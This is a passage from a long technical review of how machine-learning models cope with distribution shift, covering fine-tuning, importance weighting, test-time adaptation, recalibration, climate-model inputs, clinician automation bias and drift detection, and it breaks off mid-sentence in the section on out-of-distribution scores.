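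CLIP's training data came from the web and already included drawings and paintings, so the rise from about 86% to 95% does not prove that it can handle unfamiliar styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it can by training CLIP from scratch on 57 million images that a classifier had identified as natural photographs. The paper compared this model with one trained on 57 million images chosen at random from the same web collection, of which an estimated 8 to 14% were drawings, paintings and other renditions.

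| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Leaving renditions out of the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The gap stayed about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not close it. However, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

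For developers in medicine or forestry, the content of the pretraining data therefore matters more than its size. Web image datasets probably contain many cartoons but few slides from a particular laboratory's scanner. Even relevant pretraining data do not guarantee robustness, as results for the pathology models and the satellite model Galileo showed.

### Careful fine-tuning and ensembles

Fine-tuning can damage a pretrained model by overwriting features that the new site would have needed. Developers have several ways to limit this. They can train only the last layer before adjusting the rest, so that a random last layer doesn't distort the features. They can also add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, for example

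average loss + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ are the pretrained weights. A third option is to average the weights from many moments during training. Unlike IRM and alignment, these methods do not need data from several labelled sites, as *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) points out. They do assume that the pretrained features are useful at the new site.

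Weight averaging is a cheap substitute for an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. If f̄ is the average of the predictions f_k, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_k − y)² − average of (f_k − f̄)².

An ensemble's squared error is lower than its members' average error by the variance of their predictions. Suppose two networks give an ill patient (y = 1) a probability of 0.9 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, or 0.25 on average, while the averaged prediction of 0.6 has an error of 0.16. An ensemble can reduce errors that depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. If all its members rely on the same scanner mark, they make the same mistake and averaging does not help.

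In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on five DomainBed datasets, starting each method from the same CLIP model. They also divided the test images by how well the model had linked them to the right label before fine-tuning, measured by the similarity between the embeddings of the image and of a caption naming its class. The table shows average accuracy.

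| Method | All images | Well linked | Poorly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Last layer first | 66.3% | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| Weight averaging | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test site | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model perform worse than it did without fine-tuning. Weight averaging scored 8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, and CLIPood scored almost 13 points higher. CLIPood averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models and also uses the class names to guide training. These differences are much larger than those DomainBed found in 2020.

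Part of the gain may come from the settings, because Teterwak and colleagues used those each method's developers recommended instead of tuning every method equally. But ordinary fine-tuning also seems to have destroyed useful features. It reached 85.2% on PACS, about the same as DomainBed's older networks and well below the 95.0% of the linear classifier on unchanged CLIP features, although the two studies may have used different versions of CLIP.

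No method did well on the poorly linked images, although the researchers acknowledge that the line between the two groups is somewhat arbitrary. These images are harder in general, since even a model whose training included the test site reached only 75.8%, but CLIPood scored almost 19 points lower. The gap was widest for animals photographed by new cameras. CLIPood raised accuracy there from 39.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 58.5%, while a network that had also trained on photographs from the test cameras reached 92.4%.

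## What can be done with data from the new site?

If developers can get data from the place where a model will run, they no longer have to guess what will change there. Unlabelled inputs are usually easy to get, since hospitals keep thousands of scans on file and satellites photograph every field. Labels are harder to get because someone has to confirm the diagnosis or visit the field. Unlabelled inputs can be enough to correct covariate shift or label shift if the developer knows which of the two has occurred, but correcting concept shift requires labels.

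### Weighting the old cases

Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same at both sites. The old cases therefore still show the right outcomes for each input, but in the wrong proportions. The expected loss at the new site is

E_new[L] = Σ p_new(x) · p(y | x) · L(x, y; θ), summed over all inputs and outcomes.

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_old(x) turns this into an average over the old site:

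E_new[L] = E_old[w(x) · L(x, y; θ)], with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Developers can therefore use old cases to train or test a model for the new site if they weight each case by w(x), a method called importance weighting. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

Suppose people over 70 make up 10% of patients at the old hospital and 55% at the new one. Each patient over 70 in the old hospital's data gets a weight of 0.55/0.10 = 5.5, and every other patient gets 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. Developers can't count frequencies this way for images or long records, but they can train a second model to predict which site an input came from. If that model is trained on equal numbers of inputs from each site and gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the new one, the input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

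Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few cases now carry much of the total weight. If the losses vary equally in all groups, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average over

(Σw)² / Σw²

cases, which is called the effective sample size. With 1,000 training cases, of which 100 have weight 5.5 and 900 have weight 0.5, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,250. The effective sample size is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were over 70, it would be about 33. If there were none, no weight could replace them.

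Importance weighting, like group DRO, helps little with a large network that already fits every training case. It also fails if p(y | x) has changed, as it did when the broken link between tables set customers' recorded listening to zero.

### Estimating the new prevalence

Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the share of patients a model flags reveals how many are ill:

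alarm rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (alarm rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The screening programme in the first section used a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and flagged 116 of 1,000 people. The formula gives (0.116 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.02, so 2% are ill. This calculation requires no diagnoses at the new site.

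The developer can then correct each patient's predicted risk. Suppose the model was built for the clinic, where 20% of patients were ill, and predicts a 60% risk for one patient.

1. The odds of disease are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5.
2. At a prevalence of 20%, the odds before seeing the input were 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The input therefore multiplied them by 1.5/0.25 = 6.
3. At a prevalence of 2%, the starting odds are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, and multiplying by 6 gives 0.122.
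4. The corrected risk is 0.122/1.122, or about 11%.

Lipton and colleagues extended the prevalence estimate to any number of classes. Their method uses the model's confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each class for each of the others, and solves one equation per class. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible and every class at the new site also occurred in the training data.

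*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it, which can make the estimate unreliable. In the screening example, if the true specificity were 91% instead of 90%, the same alarm rate would mean a prevalence of 3.2%, and at 89% it would mean 0.8%. With 1,000 people screened, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is large for a prevalence of 2%.

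A second family of methods uses the predicted probabilities instead of the yes-or-no answers. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) describes the usual algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects each patient's risk as above, takes the average corrected risk as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. This approach uses more of the model's output but requires well-calibrated probabilities at the old site.

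### Training with unlabelled data

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled data from the old site and unlabelled data from the new one. Many methods apply the alignment penalties described in the previous section to these two sites. Others use the model to label the new inputs, then train it on its most confident predictions, called pseudo-labels. A third group changes the images. One such method replaces the coarse patterns of brightness and colour in one site's images with those from the other site, but keeps the edges and fine detail.

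Alignment can match ill patients at one site with healthy patients at the other, because nothing in the unlabelled data prevents it. Pseudo-labels can reinforce the model's own mistakes. Piratla adds that even unlabelled data may not exist in advance. If every patient counts as a new site, nobody can collect the data before the patient arrives.

### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation avoids that problem by updating the model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. It also does not need the old data, which hospitals often cannot share.

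The simplest version updates the normalisation layers found in many networks. Each layer subtracts an average from each internal value and divides by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. Suppose one value averages 1 for tumours and 0 for healthy tissue, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, and half of the training images show tumours. The layer subtracts 0.5, and the network reports a tumour if the result is positive. This gives an error rate of 0.6%. If a new scanner adds 0.5 to every value, half of the healthy images become false alarms. Recomputing the average from a batch of new images, half of which show tumours, gives 1.0 and brings the error rate back to 0.6%.

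The same step does harm if the mix of patients changes. In a batch from the old scanner that is 90% tumours, the average is 0.9, and the network misses 31% of the tumours.

A widely used method called Tent also adjusts the scale and offset of each normalised value to make the predictions more confident. It minimises their entropy, −Σ p · log(p), which is high for a 50/50 prediction and close to zero for a 99/1 prediction. This assumes that confident predictions are more often right.

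*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested both versions on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Recomputing the averages and standard deviations raised accuracy by a mean of 12.2 percentage points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. At the highest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Each method reduced accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

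Results on medical images are worse. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on lymph-node images from one of the five hospitals in WILDS, then adapted it to images from others by minimising entropy.

| New hospital | True share of tumours | Predicted before adapting | Predicted after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
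| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

At hospital 5, the shift had already moved most tumour images to the healthy side of the network's decision boundary. Tent made the network's predictions more confident, which pushed these images further to the wrong side and moved uncertain images there too, until the network classified every image as healthy. Tent's accuracy fell to about 50% on many pairs of hospitals. These failures do not show in the average over all pairs, which was 87.9% with Tent and 87.4% without adaptation.

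Nielen and colleagues prevented the collapse by weighting each image inversely to the frequency of its predicted class. If 15% of images are predicted to show tumours, each of those images gets a weight of 3.3 and every other image gets 0.59. Average accuracy rose to 96.5%. The weighting gives both classes equal influence, which suits these data because half of the images show tumours. The result is weaker evidence that the method would work in screening, where disease is rare, and the researchers acknowledge that class imbalance can disrupt it.

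*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods of adapting models that outline organs and lesions in seven kinds of medical image. The measure was the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas. At least 17 of the methods improved the score on chest X-rays, but only six did on images of glands in bowel tissue. On the gland images, the model scored 0.803 without adaptation and 0.789 with Tent, and scores across the 20 methods ranged from 0.739 to 0.871. The method that did worst on glands was the second best on skin lesions, where it raised the score from 0.853 to 0.911.

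Differences between tasks can be even larger. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), a method called SHOT raised the score for detecting lymph-node tumours from 62.3% to 80.3% but cut the score for detecting toxic comments from 55.4% to 13.9%. The toxic-comment score may have fallen because SHOT favours predictions spread evenly over the classes, while most comments are not toxic.

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that commonly cause problems for adaptation: several shifts at once, very small batches and a changing mix of classes. A hospital with several scanners that processes patients one at a time may face all three. Without labels, users also cannot measure whether a method helps, so they cannot safely pick the best of 20 methods.

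### Why unlabelled data cannot correct concept shift

The X-ray example included two possible new hospitals with identical images but different diagnoses. A method that uses no labels from the new site receives the same information in both cases, so it produces the same model, which cannot be right for both hospitals.

The same limit applies to a yield model that receives only weather data. Suppose farmers harvest 8 tonnes of wheat per hectare if they kept their old variety, and 6 tonnes in the same weather if they switched. Whatever the model forecasts, its errors in the two cases add up to at least 2 tonnes per hectare. More weather data, a larger network or a better adaptation method would not lower that minimum, but harvest records from a few fields would, because they show which case applies.

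The methods above rely on the assumption that either p(y | x) or p(x | y) has stayed the same, and we often cannot tell from unlabelled data which assumption is right. In the screening example, an alarm rate of 11.6% implied a prevalence of 2% under label shift. Suppose instead that alarms have become rarer but p(y | x) is the same as in the clinic, where 69% of people with an alarm and 2.7% of those without one were ill. The prevalence is then 0.116 × 69% + 0.884 × 2.7%, or about 10%, which is five times the estimate under label shift for the same alarm rate. Diagnosing 100 randomly chosen people would usually be enough to tell which assumption is right, since about two would be ill in the first case and ten in the second.

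### Recalibration with a few labels

Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its probabilities. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers to labelled cases from the new site:

corrected log-odds = a + b · (original log-odds).

The intercept a raises or lowers all the risks, and the slope b makes them more or less extreme. The prevalence correction above is the special case where b = 1 and a = −2.5. If b is positive, the patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUROC doesn't change.

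Sometimes a model's main problem at a new site is a wrong intercept. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The 100 test patients came from a site where the condition was less common. The AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.71 at the old site, and the calibration slope was close to 1. But the model overestimated the odds by a factor of about 2.8, which a new intercept can correct.

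Two studies seem to disagree about how many labels are needed to recalibrate a model. *MedJev* (2026) evaluated a model that had no training examples for the task. The model's predicted probabilities of death in hospital differed from the observed frequencies by 0.286 on average, and Platt scaling with 50 labelled cases reduced this to about 0.03. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) applied a statistical guideline to a model that predicts unplanned readmission at three hospitals in Tennessee.

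| Hospital | Cases required | Cases available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 14,224 | 42,303 |
| First rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 |

Fifty cases can be enough to correct a gross error, but they give only a rough estimate of how often an outcome occurs. If 20% of patients have the outcome, the standard error of the measured frequency is 5.7 percentage points with 50 patients and 0.3 points with 15,000. When the rural hospitals recalibrated with their own cases, calibration moved closer to the ideal but varied more. Pooling the data from all three hospitals gave almost the same correction as using the urban centre's data alone, because that centre supplied 88 to 97% of the cases.

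It is also unclear what area should count as local. *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris.

A few labels can also correct some kinds of concept shift. *CalibCause* (2026) graded the severity of diabetic eye disease, and graders at the new site seemed to draw the lines between grades differently. The model's agreement with them was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for a model whose training included that site. Using 200 labelled images to move the four cut-points between grades raised agreement to 0.597, which closed about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap reflects differences in the images and a smaller training set.

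### Fine-tuning and local retraining

If a model ranks patients poorly, recalibration cannot improve the ranking, so developers have to fine-tune the model on local labels or train a new one from scratch. *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* compared these two approaches on six outside groups of patients. Its model uses motion sensors to detect freezing of gait, a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which people suddenly cannot step forward. The table shows the agreement with experts, where 1 is perfect, and the amount of labelled recording after which more data brought little gain.

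| Method | Share of time frozen | Number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.73 after 50 minutes | 0.62 after 50 minutes |
| Trained from scratch | 0.71 after 90 minutes | 0.53 after 270 minutes |

Fine-tuning thus needed roughly a fifth to a half of the labelled data. *Transfer learning in ECG diagnosis* found a similar pattern in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Fine-tuning had a clear advantage on small local datasets but no consistent advantage on larger ones.

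Fine-tuning on too few labels can make a model less accurate. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) moved a model from hospital ultrasound machines to a cheap handheld probe. Fine-tuning on two images increased the average error, measured against hand-drawn outlines, from 9.5 to 11.8 mm and the share of errors above 40 mm from 5.6% to 10%. Label quality was also a limit, because the hand-drawn outlines differed from the hospital's records by 10.4 mm on average. Even a model that copied the outlines perfectly would have been about that far from the records.

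Whether the old model is worth keeping also depends on what it predicts. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* moved intensive-care models from one US database to three others. For predicting discharge, models trained from scratch on local data scored slightly higher on all three (0.823, 0.716 and 0.759) than models that started from the old one (0.815, 0.698 and 0.734). This is probably because discharge depends on free beds and local policy as well as on the patient's condition. For predicting death, the study recommends adapting the old model.

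Even hundreds of local labels do not always help. *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* tested a published model that predicts whether any tumour will remain after treatment. Its AUROC was 0.62 on 348 new patients, compared with 0.78 in its developers' own external test. Recalibration corrected the probabilities, which then ranged only from about 12% to 31%. Refitting the model's six predictors to the local patients gave an AUROC of 0.60 after allowing for overfitting. Better predictions would probably require information about the patients that these predictors do not contain.

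## Do domain knowledge and human experts make models more robust?

Data from one hospital or one climate cannot show which patterns will hold in another, but experts sometimes know. Physicists know which laws still apply in a warmer world, and doctors know which entries in a patient's record depend on local habits. Holzinger proposes three ways to use such knowledge. Developers could combine statistical learning with explicit knowledge, such as rules and graphs of how things are related. They could give experts explanations to check. They could also keep a "human in the loop" to guide or correct the model.

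### What Holzinger's proposals rest on

Holzinger argues that people generalise well from few examples and can interpret unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. In one design he describes, a medical expert asks what would have changed a prediction, then adds or deletes links in the graph that the model uses. The article includes no experiment with this design. Holzinger also introduces "causability", or how well an explanation gives an expert causal understanding, which researchers measure with a questionnaire. A high score shows that users find an explanation helpful, but not that they can tell when a prediction is wrong.

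Holzinger and colleagues (2022) extend the argument to farmers and foresters, suggesting that an expert could supply the prior, the estimate a Bayesian model starts from before using any data. Suppose a forester expects 10% of trees to have bark beetles and gives this estimate the weight of 20 inspected trees. If a crew finds beetles in 2 of 5 trees, the combined estimate is (2 + 2)/(20 + 5) = 16%, compared with 40% from the five trees alone. The prior makes the estimate more accurate if the true share is still 10%, but less accurate if an outbreak has raised it to 40%.

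The article's section on the farmer in the loop cites field trials in which sensors guided nitrogen use. In one maize field in Missouri, fertiliser use fell by 11% with no loss of yield. This result supports using the sensors but doesn't show that farmers can correct a model.

A later agenda from Holzinger's laboratory and several others, *Research Frontiers in Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction* (2025), again recommends physical knowledge, checkable explanations and human oversight. According to the agenda, models that obey conservation laws should perform better under distribution shift, but it supports this with examples of possible uses rather than new experiments. Most of the evidence for and against these ideas comes from other researchers.

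### Inputs that keep their range in a warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells about 100 km wide, which are too coarse to show single clouds, so they need a formula for how clouds, radiation and turbulence heat and moisten each cell. A neural network can learn this formula from detailed simulations, but it may fail when the climate warms.

Humidity is the main reason. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. At sea level, its upper limit is about 15 grams at 20 °C and 24 grams at 28 °C. If a network is trained on air no warmer than 20 °C, its training data contains no values above 15 grams, but air at 28 °C and 80% of the limit contains 19 grams. The relative humidity of that air, its specific humidity divided by the limit, is 80%, well within the training range.

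Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replaced three inputs in this way.

| Original input | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Specific humidity | Relative humidity |
| Temperature | Buoyancy of air rising from near the surface |
| Heat carried upwards by evaporation | The same quantity adjusted for the dryness of the air near the surface |

They tested the networks on simulations with sea-surface temperatures 4 °C below and 4 °C above a present-day reference. Some simulations were of a planet without land, and others were of an Earth-like planet. The next table shows the mean squared error (in W²/m⁴). The last column gives the error of a network that used the original inputs and was trained on the test climate.

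| Trained on | Tested on | Original inputs | Replaced inputs | Trained in test climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | 2,167 | 422 | 362 |
| Warm ocean planet | Cold ocean planet | 386 | 199 | 172 |
| Cold Earth-like planet | Warm Earth-like planet | 709 | 292 | – |
| Cold ocean planet | Cold Earth-like planet | 1,098 | 297 | 116 |
| Cold Earth-like planet | Cold ocean planet | 247 | 312 | 172 |

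When only the temperature changed, the new inputs brought the error to within 17% of the error of a network trained in the test climate. They worked less well when the planet changed, and in the last row they increased the error. When Beucler and colleagues added two standard techniques against overfitting, the new inputs gave the lower error in each of the last two rows (224 compared with 258, and 229 compared with 247).

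Whether domain knowledge helps depends on which knowledge is used. Beucler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network obeyed conservation laws almost exactly but still made large errors in a warmer climate. A network can conserve energy while putting the heat at the wrong height, for example by adding five units too many to one layer and five too few to another. Using relative humidity as an input helps because it removes most of the covariate shift, so the network no longer has to extrapolate.

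### Physical knowledge inside a running model

In these tests, each prediction started from correct inputs. In a running climate model, small errors can build up from step to step until the simulation crashes. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Noise*, trained 330 networks for each of nine designs and ran each network in a climate model for one simulated year.

With relative humidity as an input, 42.7% of the simulations finished the year, compared with 16.6% with specific humidity. Among those that finished, the typical temperature error was about 3.5 °C, with no detectable difference between the two inputs. Training on three climates instead of one raised the share that finished to 70.0% and reduced the error. All the simulations ran in a climate that the networks had trained on, so the experiment does not show whether relative humidity also helps simulations in a warmer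 climate.

Lin and colleagues trained their networks first and inserted them afterwards. NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) present in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, trains the network and the physical equations together. If x is the state of the atmosphere, the model computes its rate of change as

dx/dt = F(x) + NN(x),

where F contains the equations for large-scale motion and NN is a network that estimates the effect of clouds, rain and radiation in each vertical column of air. The program can compute gradients through both parts. Training therefore compares whole forecasts of up to five days with past weather, and adjusts the network for errors that arise from its interaction with the equations.

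Kochkov and colleagues trained a version of their model on data up to 2017 and tested it on each year from 2018 to 2022. Its errors showed no clear upward trend, while the errors of GraphCast, a purely learned model, grew with distance from the training period. The two models differ in many ways besides the physical equations, so the comparison does not prove that the equations caused the difference.

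With the sea surface 1 or 2 °C warmer, NeuralGCM reproduced some of the changes that climate scientists expect. At 4 °C its response differed from what they expect, and the warmer simulations also drifted over time. The two versions in Henn and colleagues' later comparison did not fail this way, so the failure is not inherent in the hybrid design.

Physical equations did not guarantee stability either. Kochkov and colleagues ran 37 climate simulations starting from 1980, and only 22 completed the full 40 years. They report that these 22 followed the observed warming trend, but that result excludes the 15 that failed.

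### Choosing inputs by cause

Where no equation is available, developers can draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. They add the site as a variable, with arrows to everything that it affects directly. They then look for a set of inputs z for which

p(y | z, site) = p(y | z),

meaning that the site reveals nothing more about the outcome once the inputs are known. The direct causes of the outcome satisfy this condition if the site has no other influence on the outcome. An effect of the outcome, such as a visible sign of disease, can also qualify if the disease produces it in the same way everywhere. An order for antibiotics usually does not, because it depends on hospital policy as well as on the illness.

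If the diagram is wrong, the inputs chosen from it can fail. Suppose 1,000 people arrive at each of two hospitals, and 100 at each are ill. Both hospitals keep all the ill patients overnight, but the first also keeps 10% of the healthy ones and the second keeps 50%. At the first hospital, 100 of the 190 overnight patients (53%) are ill, compared with 100 of 550 (18%) at the second. A developer who leaves out the arrow from the hospital to the overnight stay would treat the stay as a safe input, and could not discover the mistake from the first hospital's data alone.

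A superfluous arrow instead leads the developer to discard a useful input. Lin and colleagues' experiment shows that it can be hard to judge which inputs are useful. Ozone influences the heating of the upper atmosphere, so a correct diagram would include it. Leaving it out increased the temperature error, but 56.0% of simulations finished without it, compared with 42.7% with it. Lin and colleagues suspect that some inputs were redundant and made the networks more likely to learn accidental correlations.

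Data from several sites can help test a causal diagram. Holzinger recommends testing for "prediction invariance", quoting the rule that the true causal model is among those whose accuracy does not vary between settings. Taken literally, the rule can reject a correct model. Suppose 5% of younger patients and 40% of older patients fall ill at every hospital. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everyone, which is wrong for 12% of patients at a hospital where a fifth are older and 26% at one where three fifths are. Developers should instead check whether patients with the same inputs have the same risk at each site. Like invariant risk minimisation, this check can detect only differences that occur among the available sites.

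### Do experts catch a model's errors?

Holzinger calls people a "robust proxy" in decision-making, even though they make mistakes. For this to hold, their judgement has to remain independent of the model's advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

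| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was correct, but it more than doubled the chance of a correct rating when the suggestion was wrong. Even so, the most experienced group gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. That group had only five members, so its figure is uncertain.

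*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize bad advice from a model. In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Some cases came with advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Without any advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

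| Advice | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from biased advice by only about 2 points, which could be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). If the averages without explanations applied to every case, advice would do more harm than good once bias affected more than about a fifth of cases (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). The result covers only one kind of explanation, highlighted regions, which show where a model found its evidence but not whether it interpreted that evidence correctly.

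Two thirds of these clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, but training clinicians about AI may not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025, preprint) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed such training. Physicians who could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no errors. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing correct help rather than from adopting errors.

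All three experiments used prepared cases, and clinicians may be more careful or more hurried with real patients. Still, the results suggest that people often adopt a wrong answer when it is plausible and they have too little experience to challenge it. They have a better chance of catching an error if they can form their own judgement from evidence the model did not use. A farmer can turn over a leaf that a model has labelled as diseased, and a doctor can examine the patient again. A forester checking a biomass map of a distant region would have to send a crew to measure the trees.

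## How can a failing model be noticed, and when should it withhold an answer?

Users often learn the true outcome only weeks or years after a prediction, and sometimes they never do. Until then, they can only monitor the model's inputs and outputs. These checks catch some failures early but miss others, so monitoring also requires a steady supply of labelled cases.

### Drift detectors

A drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference set, usually data on which the model performed well. Some detectors compute a distance between the two sets. Others run a statistical test on each variable, or train a classifier to tell recent inputs from reference ones. A classifier with an AUROC close to 0.5 has found no difference. For images, detectors usually compare embeddings instead of pixels.

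The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common choice for single variables, looks for the largest gap between cumulative shares. Suppose 40% of the reference patients but only 30% of recent ones are under 60, and no other age gives a larger gap. The gap is then 0.10. With n patients in each set, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.36 · √(2/n),

which is 0.19 for 100 patients and 0.019 for 10,000. A small clinic would therefore get no alarm for a 10-point change, while a large hospital would get one for a 2-point change. False alarms also multiply with the number of tests. Testing 50 variables every day at the 5% level produces 2.5 false alarms a day on average.

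Even a large, genuine shift may leave the predictions unchanged. Suppose a tumour classifier's score depends on the size of the cell nuclei and not on the colour of the stain. A new stain that shifts the colour by five standard deviations will set off every drift detector without changing any prediction. A new scanner that makes the nuclei look half a standard deviation larger causes a much smaller shift, but it pushes borderline cases into the wrong class. Concept shift can occur without any change in the inputs, in which case a drift detector that monitors only the inputs will miss it.

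### Two shifted hospitals and one loss of performance

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested drift detectors on the lymph-node images from WILDS. Their model, PathGen-CLIP, classifies an image by whether it is more similar to a caption for tumour or to one for normal tissue. It had not been trained on these images, and the researchers did not adjust it. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two with other scanners served as new sites.

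The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and measured their distance from the reference set in four ways. They divided each distance by the typical distance of a random batch from the reference hospitals. The table shows only the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to the normal spread of the data.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, compared with normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
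| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

All four measures showed a large shift at both hospitals. Performance fell only at hospital 4, where the Mahalanobis distance was smaller. The 20 batches from each hospital share a scanner and stain, so the study effectively has two test cases, not 40.

Hospital 5 is also the new hospital in WILDS where Koh and colleagues' network did much worse than at familiar hospitals. The same images can therefore degrade one model's performance but not another's, so a detector that uses only the images cannot show whether a shift is harmful.

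### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. A model that gives 60% of its answers with 95% confidence and the rest with 70% should be right in 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85% of cases. Another method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it matches the model's accuracy on those cases. For example, if the model was right on 90% of old cases and its confidence exceeded 70% on the same share of old cases, the threshold is 70%. If 75% of new cases exceed that threshold, the model's estimated accuracy on them is 75%.

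Guan and Zhou propose a simpler index for yes-or-no predictions,

2 · average of |p − 0.5|,

where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. It is 0 if every prediction is a coin toss and 1 if every prediction is certain. For predictions of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, it is 0.53. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at hospital 4 and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at hospital 5, so it moved in the same direction as the AUROC at both. It does not estimate the size of a loss, and two hospitals are too few to show that the direction is reliable.

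All these methods fail when a model is confidently wrong. In the X-ray example with the scanner mark, the model was still 88% confident on average at the new hospital, where it was right only half the time. Confidence can even rise as a model gets worse. Nielen and colleagues' adapted network became more confident as it came to classify every image from one hospital as healthy, so the index would have shown an improvement.

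Every estimate made without labels has this limit, because it would be the same for the two hospitals described earlier, which had identical images but different diagnoses. Such an estimate can justify a closer look, but a good value does not prove that the model works.

### Out-of-distribution detection

A drift detector tests a whole batch of inputs, while an out-of-distribution detector tests one input at a time. The out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and flags any that score above a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs.

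The Mahalanobis distance is a common score because it takes correlations into account. Suppose two neighbouring thermometers have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, and z₁ and z₂ are their readings in standard deviations from the average. The squared distance is

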